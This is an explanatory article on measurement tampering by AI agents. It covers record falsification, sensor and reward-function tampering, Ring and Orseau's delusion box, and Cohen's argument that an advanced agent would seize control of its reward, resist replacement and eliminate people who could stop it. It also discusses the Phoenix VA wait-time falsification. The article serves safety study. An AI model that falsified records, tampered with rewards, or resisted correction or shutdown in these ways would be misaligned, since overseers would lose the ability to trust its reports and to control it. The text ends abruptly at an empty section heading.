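# Measurement Tampering: When an AI Agent Can Make Recorded Success Differ from Real Success

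## What is measurement tampering, and how does it differ from gaming a bad metric?

Measurement tampering means changing how a record depends on the world, so that the record shows a success that did not occur. In AI research, an AI agent does the tampering, and the record is whatever people use to judge its work, such as a sensor reading, log entry, test result, or dashboard figure. For instance, a coding agent may earn credit when its program passes a set of tests, which it can achieve by writing a correct program or by editing the tests.

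The real outcome is what happened in the world, such as whether a broken machine now works. The recorded outcome is what the sensor, log, test or database shows. People often see only the recorded outcome, because checking the real one is slow or expensive. They use the recorded outcome to decide how far to trust the agent and to train the agent further.

### How a record becomes a training signal

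An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some result. At each step it receives an observation, which is information about its surroundings such as a camera image or the text of a file, and then it acts. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores the results. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust the policy to increase reward. The agent tries various actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

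In a game such as chess, developers can reward the goal itself, which is winning. Elsewhere, they often can't directly measure the outcome they care about, so they reward an indirect measurement, as *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) explains. For example, they check whether a function passes its test cases when they want it to always behave properly, or count the minutes people spend on a website when they want satisfied users.

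*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical study from DeepMind and the Australian National University, distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward is what the designer wants to give for the real outcome, and the observed reward is what the agent receives. Between the world and the observed reward, some mechanism collects information, and a program called the implemented reward function turns that information into a number. Every part of this process is a physical or digital object that an agent with enough access can act on.

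Suppose a company keeps training its agent after deployment. Each week, a database records the result of every case the agent handles, and a program uses those records to compute a reward for each case. Training strengthens whatever the agent did in the high-reward cases, and the updated agent produces the next week's records. If the agent overwrote a record in one of those high-reward cases, even by accident, training strengthens the overwriting too, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes it from good work. Everitt and colleagues model the version of this loop in which the agent learns during deployment. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that gather data first and learn from it later, but they leave the details open.

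### One hundred repair tickets

Suppose an agent handles 100 repair tickets, each for one broken machine. It can restart machines, order parts, change settings and write to the ticket database. Working honestly, it can fix 70 of the machines but not the other 30. A monitoring program checks each machine 24 hours after the agent finishes and, if the machine is running, sets the ticket's status field to "repaired". The agent earns one point for every ticket with that status.

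That leaves 30 points on the table, and the agent can collect them without repairing anything.

The agent can restart the 30 machines, which then run for a day or two before failing. They are running when checked, so the status field accurately records them as running. This is gaming a metric, which means scoring well on an accurately recorded metric that fails to capture what people wanted.

It can write "repaired" into the 30 status fields itself. This is measurement tampering.

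The agent can also edit the scoring program so that every ticket earns a point whatever its status, while leaving the machines and the fields alone. This is reward-function tampering, which changes the rule that turns information into reward rather than the information given to the rule.

| What the agent does | Machines running at the 24-hour check | Tickets recorded as repaired | Machines really repaired | Observed reward |
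|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Also games the metric (restarts the other 30) | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Also tampers with the measurement (overwrites 30 fields) | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Also tampers with the reward function (changes the scoring rule) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The intended reward is 70 in every row, and the observed reward is 100 for all three shortcuts, so nobody can tell them apart from the reward alone. A compact way to see the difference is to write

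observed reward = rule(record(world)).

An agent games a metric by changing the world in a way that gets too much reward under the existing recording process and reward rule. Measurement tampering changes the recording process, which determines how the state of the world is turned into observations. Everitt and colleagues represent this process with a separate variable, Θ^O. Reward-function tampering changes the reward rule.

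The remedies differ as well. Checking the machines after 90 days would expose the restarts, but it wouldn't stop an agent with write access to the status field from changing it. Locking the database would stop that agent, but the database would still record the 30 restarts as successes. NIST, the US standards body, recommends both kinds of protection when testing AI models. The scoring function has to match what the evaluator intended and withstand subversion by the model being tested.

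The table shows a mild case, since the agent still does its 70 repairs. Repairs take time and parts, and once the agent can overwrite fields, they add nothing to its reward. An agent that overwrites all 100 fields earns the same 100 points without repairing any machines.

### Wireheading, reward hacking and specification gaming

Researchers had names for this territory before "measurement tampering", and the names overlap badly.

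The term "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats trigger the current themselves. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats kept doing so and even forgot to eat and sleep. By analogy, an AI agent wireheads when it seizes the reward signal directly. Everitt and colleagues apply the word to tampering with the reward program or its output. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had used it more loosely. Its example is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score, which is measurement tampering in the terms of the repair example.

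"Reward hacking" covers both measurement tampering and gaming a bad metric. Amodei and colleagues use the term for any easy solution that formally maximises the objective while perverting the designer's intent. In their example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, which spoils the measurement of mess. If its reward instead depends on how much bleach it uses, on the theory that bleach use goes with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The measurement of bleach use is still accurate, but the robot has exploited a bad choice of metric.

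Anthropic defines "specification gaming" roughly as satisfying the letter of a task but not its spirit. Many authors treat the term as a synonym for reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but a few lines later it lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what happens in training and "specification gaming" for how a model behaves once in use.

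That last distinction has some substance. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that a deployed model that cheats on a task need not have learned to cheat from a faulty reward. Training on documents about reward hacking can also cause the behaviour, and perhaps so can a general persistence learned under a sound reward. Calling every such case "reward hacking" therefore assumes a particular cause. For the repair agent, cheating on the task and corrupting the reward overlap, because a ticket it falsifies one week becomes part of its training signal the next.

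*AI Finds A Way* (2026) groups cases by whether the fix is to rewrite a flawed reward or to close a loophole in the environment when the reward is reasonable. The restarted machines are in the first group and the writable status field is in the second, though the paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together define the task.

How measurement tampering relates to these terms is not settled. Everitt and colleagues call it "RF-input tampering" (RF for reward function), meaning that the reward function runs exactly as written but on false information. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also include Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The paper is not quite consistent about how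 input tampering relates to gaming. Its introduction sets gaming outside the scope of reward tampering, but a later section describes input tampering as the kind of gaming in which a corrupted input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. The later account is more careful. It also makes clear that plenty of gaming involves no tampering, since a reward function may give high reward for a state of the world that nobody wanted, and the agent can simply bring about that state.

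Roger and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research, who built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, also class it as a type of specification gaming, but they define it more narrowly. The agent must subvert several measurements at once, and those measurements must be reliable enough that they would not all fail together by chance. A strict reading excludes the repair agent, whose success rests on one field. It would qualify if it also had to forge the machine's own sensor log and a confirmation from the customer. Requiring several measurements helps with detection, because an agent that fakes only two of three records leaves a contradiction. The measurements can come from one instrument, such as a video camera, because its footage contains many details that have to agree. A single record is enough to study what an agent gains by corrupting it.

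### A picture in front of the camera

Roger and colleagues acknowledge in their glossary that the same act can be specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on how precisely someone has written the reward down. Suppose an agent changes a ticket's status to "repaired" without repairing the machine. If the written rule is "one point for each ticket marked repaired", the agent has followed it, and the act is specification gaming. If the rule is "one point for each machine repaired", the agent has gained points it didn't earn under the rule, and the act is reward tampering. One reader of the paper objected online that this was too slippery. The reader asked what separates measurement tampering from other specification gaming if it can be specification gaming itself, and in what sense the measurements were robust in the first place.

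In a borderline case, a camera pointed at the machine's status light replaces the monitoring program, and the agent tapes a photograph of a green light in front of the lens. The agent has not touched the camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it.

Everitt and colleagues still count holding a picture in front of a camera as tampering. They look at how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, rather than to the world as a whole. Some changes in that relation are harmless, such as those caused by a robot turning its head, so they count a change as tampering only when it goes outside the range the designer intended. A footnote suggests a rough way to find the relation, which is to change the feature and see what happens to the reading. If a photograph of a green light is held in front of the camera, the image stays green even when the real light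 turns red.

The difficulty still arises with the restarted machines, because the recipe's result depends on which feature we choose. If the feature is whether the machine is running after 24 hours, the check still responds to it, and the restart is gaming. If the feature is whether the machine has been properly repaired, the check no longer responds to it, because a restarted machine passes whether or not it has been repaired, and the recipe doesn't distinguish the restart from the photograph.

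The objection is right that nobody can classify the act by looking at the act alone. Someone first has to state what the instrument should register. That is usually easy ("running at 24 hours", "the colour of the light"), and then the cases can be told apart. Gaming leaves the instrument accurate about the stated quantity but separates that quantity from the goal, whereas tampering makes the instrument inaccurate about the quantity itself. Where nobody has stated the quantity, or people disagree about it, arguing over the label is probably a waste of time, and it is more useful to say whether the failure lies between the instrument and the quantity or between the quantity and the goal.

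### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

People under pressure to meet a metric have also done all of this. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs investigated the department's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. The department wanted patients to have an appointment within 14 days, and the Phoenix system's reported waiting times counted towards its leaders' awards and salary increases.

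The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) reported interim findings from a random sample of 226 new patients' primary-care appointments. Three months later, its *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reported the final findings and tested the claims the hospital's director made in a self-assessment.

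| Measure | Recorded or claimed | Found by the inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, 226 new patients (fiscal year 2013) | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days (August 2013) | 50% | about 16% |
| All primary-care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted (June to August 2013) | 86% | about 59% |

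Some of this was clear measurement tampering. For an established patient, the recorded wait ran from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come in, to the day of the appointment. Schedulers would find the next free slot, ask whether the veteran could accept it, back out of the program, and then enter the slot's date as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero. Of 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors whom the investigators asked, 30 said they worked from availability and not from the patient's wishes, and the hospital's data showed no wait for 66% of established patients' primary-care appointments. Eleven staff described "fixing" appointments with waits over 14 days, or being told to do so, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date. This shortened the recorded wait, but the patient still came in on the same day.

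There was also gaming at the hospital. Part of the primary-care doctors' performance pay depended on another measure the hospital tracked, the "third-next available appointment", which is the number of days until the third open slot in a doctor's diary. A doctor could keep the number low by leaving slots empty, and an internal email describes a doctor whose 8 a.m. slots mostly went unused. The number was correct because those slots really were open, but about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic waiting list in the month when the hospital's average was at its best.

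The biggest discrepancy in the table is a borderline case, like the photograph. For new patients, the clock started only when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Staff kept paper printouts of requests in their desks for days or weeks before that, and the inspector general traced most of the gap between 24 and 115 days to this period. The recorded figure was accurate as the time since data entry, which was of little use, but false as the time since veterans had asked for care. Not all of the delay was deliberate. Staff described backlogs, and one doctor guessed in an email to a colleague that poor management of the list was making the numbers look good. The 91-day gap therefore shows how much recorded waits differed from actual waits, but not how much of the difference was due to falsification.

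The final review identified more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting for appointments but not on the official list. It could not conclusively attribute any deaths to the delays. The department took back the director's $8,495 award and 1.5% pay rise, and the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. It was hard to establish how much of the data had been altered maliciously, because certain audit controls in the scheduling software had been off. At the inspector general's request, the department turned them on at all its medical facilities.

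## Why would an ideal reward maximiser choose to deceive its own senses?

The staff in Phoenix altered records that other people read. An AI agent may also be able to alter the information it receives itself. This can increase the agent's reward when the reward is part of that information, even though an agent with false information will plan badly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of agent would deceive themselves in this way. Their agents are mathematical idealisations with unlimited computing power. They always find the best strategy for their aims, so if they deceive themselves, poor reasoning is not the cause.

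### The delusion box

According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Ring and Orseau start from such a model and then weaken the separation.

In the starting model, the history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The environment is a computer program, but the agent doesn't know which one. The agent gives every possible program a prior probability, which is its degree of belief in that program before seeing any evidence, and discards programs that would have produced observations different from those in h. The total prior probability of the remaining programs is ρ(h).

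A utility function scores each history, and a horizon function sets how much each future step counts. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total future utility, weighted by the horizon function. The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It maximises reward and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability.

Ring and Orseau then divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, such as the machines and the ticket database in the repair example. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and it can change anything that passes through. Each step works like this:

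1. The agent sends an action with two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. Here dₜ is a program for the box, and aᵉₜ is an ordinary action, such as restarting a machine.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation, oᵉₜ.
3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation, and the agent receives the result, oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ).

At first the box runs a program that changes nothing, so the agent sees exactly what the inner environment sends. If the inner environment later sends "machine 31 has failed, reward 0", the agent could have the box change this to "machine 31 has failed, reward 1".

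The box stands for any shortcut of this kind that a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau assume for simplicity that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box. This favours the agent, because a supervisor in the inner environment can't punish the agent for what is in the box.

### Four agents with different aims

Whether an agent uses the box depends on what it maximises. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

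| Agent | Utility | Future steps that count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations show the goal reached (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Yes |
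| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out more possible environments | Only the step at a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently, if it is optimal |

The reinforcement-learning agent can make the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. But the agent may not be certain that the box exists, and without a box the same action might achieve nothing. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic value for using the box with an optimistic value for leaving it alone.

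An agent that tries to use the box gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Even if it gets nothing otherwise, the attempt is worth at least P.

If the agent works honestly, it gets r̄ in a world with a box. Suppose it would get the full 1 in a world without one. Honest work is then worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄).

Using the box is certain to be better once P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

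P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that can honestly repair 70 of 100 machines has r̄ = 0.7, so the bound is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. If it is 80% sure that the box exists, using the box is worth at least 0.80 and honest work is worth at most 0.76.

The bound rises with r̄ because a well-rewarded agent has less to gain from cheating. At r̄ = 0.7, the box adds only 0.3 if it exists, while a failed attempt could lose the agent a whole point, so the agent needs odds better than 10 to 3 that the box exists. The bound is about 0.53 for an agent that earns 0.1 honestly, about 0.95 for one that earns 0.95, and 1 only for one that already earns the maximum.

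The bound is the latest point at which the agent switches, so it does not provide a safety margin. The agent may switch much sooner, because the derivation assumes that a failed attempt forfeits all reward. Suppose the agent can send a program to the box and do its honest work in the same step, and the program does nothing if there is no box. Its expected reward is then P + (1 − P)r̄, which is more than r̄ for any P above zero, unless honest work already earns the maximum. The agent would therefore send the program even if it thought the box was very unlikely to exist.

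The agent also has to learn about the box, because at the start it doesn't know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that it has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument and says that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. But even very capable agents don't always explore enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI may never converge to acting optimally if it starts with a bad prior, although deliberate exploration can alleviate this. So an agent could in principle never discover the box, and would then keep working without tampering.

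*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like these, includes a small version of the problem. The agent moves around a grid, and if it reaches a certain tile, it can modify its sensors so that every reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by the intended rules.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard writes that the arguments for using the box "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The inequality is simple algebra, but the claim that a learning agent will come to satisfy it is weaker.

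### Goals, predictions and knowledge

An agent can have a reason to use the box even without a reward signal. The goal-seeking agent's goal is written into its utility function, but that function measures success only through the agent's observations. The agent can therefore use the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.

Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the shortest convincing fake series takes 3. Each step of delay halves the value, so the honest route is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the fake one is worth at least P × 2⁻³. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. If faking saves only one step, P has to exceed one half. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to fake long projects.

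The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the real world is hard to predict. The lower an environment's prior probability, the more mistakes the agent makes while learning it, and complex environments have low prior probabilities. The agent makes fewer mistakes learning only that its environment contains a delusion box than learning everything about that environment. It can then program the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predict that output perfectly.

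The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the inner environment from the row of zeros, because it would see zeros whatever that environment did. At best it learns that its world contains a delusion box, which is true of many possible worlds. Real observations can eliminate most of those worlds, so the agent does better by leaving the box alone.

This last argument applies to an optimal agent, which already knows the true environment when it predicts the results of its actions. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-like abilities. That design seems poor for most purposes. For example, a knowledge-seeking repair agent would have no reason to repair anything, and might learn more by leaving the machines broken. Hibbard similarly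 objects that the knowledge seeker's utility function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want. He proposes computing utility from an agent's learned model of the world instead.

### Why the agent doesn't stop there

Ring and Orseau's second result is that an agent with its reward fixed at the maximum may still have something to lose, so it may not be harmless even though it can gain nothing more.

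They move the agent's own code into the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it, while an outside computer runs whatever code is there. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under two conditions:

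- The code can only ever be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can alter its reward without losing any other information, so it still sees what is happening in the inner environment, including the true reward.

While its code is intact, the agent sets the box to report 1, so it receives a reward of 1. If something replaces the code with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they choose the same actions.

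If the repair agent had such a box, it would no longer have any reason to repair machines, but it would have a reason to stop the company from replacing its software. It would have this reason even though nobody has programmed self-preservation into it, because survival is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps an agent get more reward.

The equivalence with the survival agent depends heavily on the restriction to two possible programs. If a replacement program also kept the box reporting 1, the reward would keep coming, so the original agent would have no reason to resist replacement and the equivalence would fail. The agent protects its future reward, and it protects its code only when the reward depends on that code. Ring and Orseau say that the special case "bears a more general meaning" and that real agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They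 consider it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents, but they don't prove it.

The second condition, that the agent can still see, separates the reward maximiser from the other two agents that use the box. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but note that it can still reason and receive information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their whole observations, so they become blind to threats. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If it can reach its real goal safely, it might do that instead. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because looking at the world helps it survive but causes prediction errors.

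The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its code intact, because it cannot learn if it becomes a simpleton. But it must also keep finding things it didn't expect. Ring and Orseau conclude that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent, though the danger of its code being changed makes it more timid.

### Why an agent would go looking for the box

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent finds the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to look for it. They consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. For instance, people might give it a large reward when they like something about the world and leave it to work out what they liked. They find that such an agent can never separate the message about its goal from the goal itself.

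In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a thought experiment about a magic device that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The metric is perfect, so the agent cannot game it. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that people could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly.

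The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The distal (far from the agent) hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the display, while the proximal (near the agent) hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the camera and the display, the two numbers have always been equal, so no amount of past data favours either hypothesis.

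An experiment can distinguish the distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the display, from the proximal hypothesis, that it is the number in the camera's image. Suppose the display reads 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the software reads the number in the camera's image. The result could not have favoured the distal hypothesis, since every reward has to arrive through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

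The sheet of paper is a simple delusion box, and the agent now knows that it works. This knowledge distinguishes its failure from some others in machine learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that looks right in training but later proves wrong. Its example is an agent that learned to run to the end of a game level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Cohen attributes such failures to an agent that was not open-minded enough to consider the right hypothesis. The agent with the sheet of paper, however, considered both hypotheses and correctly concluded where its reward comes from.

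The full argument has six assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding something out.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis over the proximal one.
4. It can test the hypotheses at a small cost.
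5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some course of action would let it take control of its reward and keep control.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run the experiment, and even a small suspicion can be enough. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step honestly, gives the proximal hypothesis a 10% chance, and would lose one step's reward by testing it. If the hypothesis is true, the paper adds 0.3 to every later reward. With 1,000 steps to go, the expected gain from the test is about 0.1 × 0.3 × 999, or 30 points, against a loss of 0.7. With five steps to go, the expected gain is only 0.12, so the agent should not run the test.

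An agent with a long future therefore doesn't need to be 77% sure of the box before it acts. A 10% suspicion is enough to justify the test, which then resolves the uncertainty. This calculation depends heavily on the horizon, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave this way, because an experiment takes up too much of the time it cares about.

Under Assumptions 5 and 6, tampering leads to catastrophe. Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to ensure that nothing ever stops it from getting a high reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera sensor and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

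The agent would never treat its reward as safe enough. Cohen's example is a comet that might hit the sensor. If more energy and materials would cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would use them. People also need energy, for instance to grow food, and assumption 6 implies that they would lose the competition for it.

### Objections to the argument

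Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for some agents. For a program that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and how that computer gives reward. The program would have no reason to test the more complicated hypothesis, and could hardly do so by making chess moves. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it must represent.

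An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. The agent can then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is what the camera records unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis fits all the training data but is slightly more complicated, and Cohen left open whether enough additions of this kind could make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis.

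The interviewers also asked why an agent would take over the world when it could just edit the memory that holds its reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the edit is a good plan only if the agent can also stop them. For the same reason, he doubted that the argument applies to agents too weak to take control.

That answer depends on people noticing the tampering. If nobody checks the machines, the repair agent can overwrite a status field undetected, without needing power over anyone. Assumptions 5 and 6 are necessary for the catastrophe, but much weaker agents can have a reason to tamper with a measurement.

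A more basic objection is that an agent can understand where its reward comes from without trying to get it. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question from what an ideal reward optimizer would do. Cohen and his critics disagree about whether very high ability would force an agent to become a reward optimizer.

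Cohen thinks it would, at least for agents that have to learn new tasks as they go. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first attempts to work out what raises the score, then do it. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

Critics replied online that a player can use the score to learn what counts as winning and still not care about a score it gets by cheating. They also pointed out that a true reward maximiser would tamper with the score and stop playing well, so it would not be the best player. One critic compared the agent to a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than meditation but declines them.

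The critics are right that the argument has a gap. Under Assumption 1, the agent knows how to get reward, but the conclusion follows only if the agent also acts on that knowledge.

Cohen instead describes an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as a reward maximiser convinced of the distal hypothesis. On that reading, the dispute is about assumption 3 and whether training can make an agent so sure of the hypothesis that it never runs the test.

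Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what really happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such situations before they arise and remove behaviour that fails to collect the available reward. This is a prediction about future training methods, and it would not apply to a system whose training never included an opportunity to tamper.

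## What do causal diagrams show about when tampering pays?

In Cohen's thought experiment, the agent had to hold a sheet of paper in front of a camera to learn where its reward came from. The system's builders could have worked out the source beforehand, because they know what the agent can touch and what the reward program reads. They can represent this knowledge in a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance variables and rewards. They can then check which variables the agent could benefit from influencing, including those that make up its own record.

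Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave when trained to maximise an objective. These predictions require arrows that represent causes, not just correlations, so the method borrows from the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Koller and Milch were the first to combine Pearl's approach with game theory, and later researchers brought the diagrams closer to his causal models.

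### How to read a diagram

A square node is a decision, where the agent chooses an action. A round node is a chance variable, which represents some other part of the world that matters to the problem, such as whether a machine is running. A diamond node is a utility, the number the agent maximises, which here is its reward.

A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, marks something the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent can't base a decision on a variable that has no information link to that decision. Arrows never form a loop, so no variable can affect itself, even indirectly.

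For one repair ticket, with a dashed arrow for the information link, the honest version looks like this:

fault report ⇢ action → machine → status field → reward

The agent reads the fault report and acts on the machine. The monitoring program then sets the status field, and the scoring program turns the field into a reward. The graph shows only which variables can affect which others. Separate probabilities specify how strong those effects are, for instance that a repair attempt succeeds 70% of the time.

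### The path rule

Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal for an agent only if X lies on a directed path (a route that follows the arrows forwards) from a decision to a reward. Without such a path, the agent can gain nothing by influencing X.

The first half of the path, from the decision to X, shows whether the agent can influence X. A chess player would benefit if the opponent resigned immediately, but has no move that makes this happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to criticise an earlier definition of incentives, which included the resignation because it was based only on what an agent would like to control. The second half, from X to the reward, shows whether X matters to the agent. If the repair agent's work warms the server room but the temperature doesn't affect the reward, the heat is a side effect.

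In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and thus more predictable. If the reward instead comes from clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, no path from the posts to the reward runs through the changed opinions, but the system still has a reason to find posts the user would like.

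Formally, let U be the total reward when the agent follows an optimal policy. Let U_{X_d} be the total reward if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's real decision affected everything else as before. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected values of U and U_{X_d} differ. The theorem is that a diagram with one decision permits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

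A diagram that permits an instrumental goal does not prove that the real system has one. If there is no path, the two rewards are equal whatever the probabilities are, so the diagram rules the goal out. If there is a path, some choice of probabilities will produce an incentive, but the real system's probabilities may not. For example, the scoring program may read the status field and then multiply it by zero.

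The path rule also applies to intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under a formal definition of intention, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a directed path from its decision to its utility passes through that outcome. If an agent deletes a log while freeing disk space, and no path leads from the log to its reward, the record is wrong, but the agent did not damage it as a means to reward.

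### The observation node

In the simplest reinforcement-learning model, the reward depends directly on the true state of the world, so there is no record to corrupt. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, insert one. The observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θ^Oₜ).

Here Sₜ is the state of the world, and Θ^Oₜ is the observation node, which sets how that state becomes an observation. For a camera, Θ^O includes where the lens points and what covers it. For a database, it includes whatever determines the contents of a field. The agent's action can change Θ^O as well as the world, which creates two routes to the reward at the next step:

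- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes the world and the observation reflects the change;
- A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes how the observation depends on the world.

Both routes pass through O₂, which is the reward function's only input, so the function must give the same reward for the same observation, whichever route produced it. Under the path rule, changing Θ^O may be an instrumental goal.

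Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small simulated board of square tiles. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the designer wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. The board has three rocks and one real diamond. In the version with tampering, four tiles are visible and the agent can add fake diamonds to the view, but adding a fifth clears them all.

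The paper gives no reward totals for this version. If every diamond in view earns one point per step, honest play earns at most 1 per step, because only one diamond exists. Four fakes earn 4, while the intended reward is 0 because the goal area is empty. With all four tiles full, the real diamond can't add to the observed reward, so the agent has a reason to stop at four fakes rather than fetch it.

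### When the agent relies on the same observation

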